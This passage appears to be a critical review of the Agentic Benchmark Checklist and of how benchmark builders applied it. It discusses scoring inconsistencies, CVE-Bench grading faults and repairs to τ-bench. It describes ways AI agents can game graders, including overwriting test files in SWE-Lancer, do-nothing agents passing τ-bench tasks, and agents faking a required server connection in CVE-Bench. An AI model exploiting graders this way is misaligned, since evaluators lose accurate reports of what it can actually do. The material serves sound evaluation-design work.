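Seven benchmarks score below 100 on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. The paper describes the first seven as "7 benchmarks violating task validity", but their faults are very different. MLE-bench is included only because its instructions omit the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer is also included, but it scores 80 on task validity even though an agent could score 100% on the benchmark by overwriting the test files. τ-bench is not included, because Zhu and colleagues deducted the points for its do-nothing loophole under outcome validity.

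The scoring was stricter for WebArena than for τ-bench. WebArena lost the point awarded for having no exploitable vulnerabilities because a do-nothing agent could pass 4.4% of its tasks, while τ-bench kept that point even though a do-nothing agent passed 38% of its airline tasks. Deducting the point from τ-bench too would have lowered its overall score by only 3.3 points and its ranking by one place, because each task check counts for one-thirtieth of the total, however serious the fault.

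The outcome checks vary much more in weight, because only the checks for a benchmark's grading methods apply to it. Eight applied to τ-bench, each worth 4.2 points of its overall score. Only one applied to MLE-bench. It covered whether agents could exploit the benchmark's quality metric, and it was worth 33.3 points. If the assessors had decided the other way, MLE-bench would have scored 60.8 and dropped from first place to sixth.

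Other ranks also depend on single judgments. SWE-bench Verified earned a point for verified tests, but the reason given is that the tests come from the software projects and that the paper "does not mention any verification process". The point is probably deserved, since professional developers had vetted the tasks for OpenAI. Without it, the benchmark would have come last with 43.6. WebArena earned a point for evidence of its AI judge's accuracy because its builders had measured that accuracy, but the main text of the ABC paper lists WebArena as violating the same check. Without this point, WebArena would have scored about 42 and come last.

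KernelBench's assessment has a similar conflict. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues use KernelBench as the example of a benchmark that leaves data behind between runs, but in the appendix they give it the point for clearing such data. They also write in the appendix that KernelBench runs kernels in separate processes, and that it runs the reference kernel in the same process as the agent's kernel.

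Yes/no scoring hides how well a benchmark meets a check. KernelBench got all three points for dealing with known flaws, though the assessors wrote beside each one that the effort was not sufficient. Cybench got three reporting points, for discussing flaws, measuring them and advising readers about them, because the assessors had found no flaws to report. All ten benchmarks got the point for clearly explaining how their results relate to the capability of interest, which a benchmark can get even if its explanation is wrong.

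Zhu and colleagues published a written reason for every point they gave or withheld, so outsiders can find these conflicts and recalculate the scores. They also ran separate experiments to measure how far the main flaws distorted results, and those measurements are a better guide to severity than the scores. For example, KernelBench scored zero for outcomes, but the size of the problem is clearer from the finding that it overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

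The project's team, which includes Andy Zhang, who led the work on Cybench, did all ten assessments. Zhu and colleagues invite others to assess benchmarks and submit the results through the website. If a second group assessed the same ten benchmarks, the results would show how much the scores depend on who assigns them.

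## How benchmark builders responded

### The CVE-Bench revision

Zhu and colleagues tried ABC on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark from their own laboratory. Its grader reports success if the agent achieves one of several listed results, such as making a web application unavailable. They present this as an example of using ABC during development, but the benchmark was already public. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes the revision as an upgrade to a benchmark that had won a prize in the SafeBench competition and a spotlight at the machine-learning conference ICML.

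For one type of attack, the agent has to make a database run a specific command. The grader passed the agent if the command appeared in the database's log. A command can appear in the log without having run, so some failed attempts counted as successes. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

For another type of attack, the agent has to make the application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether the server had received a connection. Agents kept passing in trial runs, so the authors suspected a bug. They found that agents could connect to the server themselves because it was on the same network. After the authors fixed this, success rates fell by 10%.

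The 32.5-point overestimate must come from agents or runs other than those in CVE-Bench's first results. In those results, agents using GPT-4o exploited at most 13% of the vulnerabilities, and a score of 13% can't be 32.5 points too high.

The authors link both faults only loosely to items on the checklist. They place the log fault under the check that the ground truth must include every successful end state. Breaking that rule would make a grader fail agents that had succeeded, but this grader passed agents that had not. The check against end states that a trivial change can produce fits better. They cite the oracle-solver check for the network fault, but they actually investigated an odd result in trial runs, which is a separate check. The checklist seems to have helped mainly by prompting them to look for faults.

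The review of CVE-Bench was worth doing, because it found serious grading faults even though an expert had vetted every task for the builders and a conference had accepted the work. According to Zhu and colleagues, cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. But the same laboratory built the benchmark, wrote ABC and chose the case, so nobody can tell how much ABC contributed beyond what a careful second review would have achieved without it. Finding out would require two groups of reviewers to check several benchmarks, one group with ABC and one without.

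### Papers that apply the list

By 2026, benchmark builders outside UIUC Kang Lab were using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC). The lab's printable form has a score column beside each question, but the builders of two benchmarks answered in prose instead.

*BankerToolBench* (2026) tests agents on the work of investment bankers, and its builders state that it satisfies all the relevant criteria in ABC. An automated grader scores the agents' work using a rubric. The builders report that this grader matches human grades more consistently than a second human grader does, and that scores vary little between repeated runs. They keep extra tasks private so that they can detect models that have overfitted to the public ones and update the benchmark later.

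BankerToolBench also reports the score of an agent that does nothing, which is 0 because the agent submits no files. This rules out the loophole in τ-bench, but it is an easy test to pass. Scoring an agent that submits a blank spreadsheet, or the instructions pasted into a document, would better show whether the rubric gives credit for worthless work.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) checks AGENT4SCI, a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning methods, against the three parts of ABC. The builders closed shortcuts that trial runs had exposed. The agent cannot reach the held-out test data, and a separate agent calculates its score with a standard program. An auditing agent reads the record of each run for signs of cheating, and the builders compared its verdicts with those of people. They acknowledge that the main thing missing is a baseline from human researchers.

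*SciVisAgentBench* (2026) adopts ABC's two validity conditions for a benchmark of agents that visualise scientific data. To support task validity, its builders classified the skills such an agent needs and labelled each task with those it should test. They conclude that an agent must have at least one of those skills to complete a task, but the labels don't show this because they only record what the builders intended. τ-bench's refusal tasks also had a clear purpose, and an agent that did nothing passed them. To confirm the conclusion, someone still has to run an agent without the skill and see whether it passes.

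All these builders assessed their own work, as did the builders of AutoTune, a benchmark for calibrating traffic simulations. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) applies BetterBench, a 2024 checklist of 47 practices for AI benchmarks, to AutoTune. It sets aside eight practices as relevant only to AI models and reports that AutoTune meets 38 of the other 39.

These results are much better than those of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, none of which met every reporting check. Builders who have a checklist before they start can design to it, so some of the difference is probably real. But builders also decide which questions apply to their benchmark and what counts as meeting them. AutoTune's appendix describes how it did on each item, which at least lets outsiders dispute the assessment. Outside auditors have to use judgement too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi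 relied on one scorer for their disclosure audit, and they call an audit with several raters the natural next step.

Zhu and colleagues invite outside assessments, exploits and fixes through a website, but in September 2025 it still listed only their own ten assessments. The BankerToolBench and AGENT4SCI papers include their checklist answers in appendices, which makes the answers harder to compare across benchmarks.

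Some evaluation libraries have their own standards. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, has an *Evaluation Checklist*. Arcadia Impact maintains the collection under contract to the institute, according to Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards. Parts of the checklist deal with upkeep that ABC doesn't cover, such as crediting code copied from other projects and updating the documentation when shared files change. The institute helped write ABC, but that doesn't make the library's checklist an adoption of it.

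### Repairs to τ-bench and newer web tasks

τ-bench's airline tasks turned out to have many more faults than the do-nothing loophole. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on several benchmarks, now uses only 26 of the 50 tasks in its main results. Its page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains why it leaves out the other 24. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy does not allow it to cancel. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks referred to past dates, which made the requested changes impossible.

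ABC's assessors had given τ-bench full marks on the task checks, including those for correct ground truth and solvable tasks, yet 48% of the airline tasks had problems serious enough for the leaderboard to drop them. An assessor can confirm that builders took steps to verify their tasks without learning whether the steps worked. Yao and colleagues did their repeated trial runs on the retail tasks, and someone has to work through an airline task to find a wrong passenger name in it.

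Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote ABC, also work on the leaderboard, but its page does not credit ABC with the repair. It links instead to *SABER*, a paper about agents' mistakes when they change data. The reasons listed there for dropping tasks do not include the do-nothing loophole. The leaderboard dropped 24 tasks and kept 26, and those 26 could include all, some or none of the 19 tasks that an idle agent passed. Running an idle agent on the smaller set would show how many remain.

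Removing tasks also makes scores less precise. The highest accuracy on the 26 remaining tasks is 83.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±14 percentage points by the usual formula. The same score on 50 tasks would have an interval of about ±10 points. The next two agents scored 80.8% and 78.5%, so 26 tasks are too few to distinguish the three reliably. Correcting the faulty tasks would avoid this loss of precision, but it takes more work than deleting them.

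Sierra, the company that built τ-bench, announced more than 75 task fixes with a later version, τ³-bench. The fixes also carry over to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents. Two of its seven tasks reuse τ³-bench's data and graders directly, so they include both the corrections and any errors that remain.

Refusal tasks are still common in τ²-bench, the version in between. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses all 50 of its airline tasks and 40 of its retail tasks, partly because so many of them require the agent to refuse the customer's request. On these tasks, a grader that checks only the outcome can give a different result from one that checks the agent's behaviour. The tasks are worth keeping because a real customer service agent must sometimes refuse.

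On ABC's website, Zhu and colleagues recommend grading the process as well as the outcome. When an agent refuses a request, a grader could check that it read the ticket's conditions and told the customer the correct reason. But builders might accept only one procedure and fail agents that use another valid one.

Some newer benchmarks put each task through more review before release. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests agents on web applications filled with invented documents, messages and user accounts. Its builders first run an AI agent on every proposed task and discard the tasks it solves on the first attempt. A second annotator then confirms in the live application that each remaining task is feasible, and finalizes the grading criteria.

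The first step removes easy tasks, but it also raises the share of broken ones, because no agent can solve an impossible task. The second annotator has to catch these. The first step also won't reliably find tasks that an idle agent can pass, because a capable agent may take some action and fail them. GPT-4o's results on τ-bench's airline tasks suggest this, since it scored lower than an idle agent. Running an idle agent as well would take very few resources.

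### Later guidance

Official guidance has been slower to address agents. In July 2026, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, excluded agentic evaluations from its scope. It notes that many of its practices apply to these evaluations, but that they also raise additional methodological problems. The document also doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, which are ABC's main subjects.

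Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a more practical guide in November. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026) advise builders to start from existing tasks and tools so they can spend their effort on expert knowledge and validation. A Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes their worked example, in which a physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse measurements of graphene, a form of carbon, by fitting curves to the peaks in a spectrum. The result is a ratio that indicates how many defects the sample has.

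Before running any models, the benchmark's builders tested the grader with a script that read off the heights of the peaks without fitting curves. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The builders added a check on the fitted values for each peak. The script is a trivial agent in ABC's sense, but it is better designed than an agent that does nothing, because it tests whether an agent can pass without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

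They then read the transcripts, the full records of what each agent did. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its 24 attempts, three at each of eight artificial spectra. In 11 of those failures it produced no results file, and in only two did it fit the curves wrongly. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at fitting curves. The example is small, but reading 13 failures takes little time, and here it changed the diagnosis.

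The guide also covers the software around the model in more detail than ABC does. It cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which changing the agent software lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap narrowed when agents had more time for each task, so the audit attributes it more to time limits than to ability. Naming the agent software would not have revealed this, so builders also need to report the time limit.

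Keeping test questions private limits contamination but makes outside scrutiny harder. Ghosh and colleagues propose that builders protect the questions but publish the harness, the grading method and the reasons for the task design. Their own pre-release checklist has only six items. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) refers readers to the guide for designing an evaluation and covers how to run a large private benchmark with agent software that was not made for it.

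*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026) used the terms task validity and outcome validity alongside construct validity. Steunebrink also wants tasks to have real business or industrial value, to come from experts in the field and to be difficult for the best current models. The results should help diagnose failures as well as give an average score. ABC doesn't include any of these criteria, so a benchmark could grade a pointless task perfectly and still do well on ABC. But expert authors and valuable tasks don't prevent grading errors, and selecting for difficulty carries the same risk as WebArena-Pro's filter.

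Steunebrink's other main addition concerns rubrics, which ABC covers only through its general checks on AI judges. Much professional work has no single right answer, so the grader must apply several criteria. Steunebrink classifies these by which part of the agent's work they examine, how the grader verifies them, how they affect the score, and where they came from. Builders should also compare AI judges with people in a pilot and run control submissions through the grader. One good control is a polished report with a wrong conclusion, which would show whether the rubric rewards presentation over substance.

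### The cost of repeated checks

A benchmark that passes a review may not stay valid. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identifies 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark that agents could pass by a shortcut. Several agents completed such tasks honestly, but the tasks are still invalid because another agent might take the shortcut. Nineteen of the 24 had faults in the evaluation process or in hidden data that the benchmark had not properly isolated. The paper calls for a new audit whenever the task's software, the grader, the harness or the scoring rule changes.

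Going through 43 checks after every such change would take a lot of skilled time. AI can do some of this work. Inspect Evals provides instructions that a coding agent can follow to bring an evaluation up to its standards. This suits checks on documentation or software versions, but it is less clear that an agent can judge whether a task requires the skill in its description.

*Benchmark Factory* (2026) automates much more, building benchmarks from existing datasets and accepting them based partly on whether models rank in the expected order. Experts who audited the accepted benchmarks still found tasks with incomplete instructions. A ranking test can easily miss such faults, because unclear instructions may lower every model's score and leave the order unchanged. The expected order can also be wrong. The builders had placed Claude Opus 4.6 above Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet did at least as well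 under three graders and a check that ran the code, so the builders put the two models in the same tier. They recommend that a person review every decision to accept or reject a benchmark.
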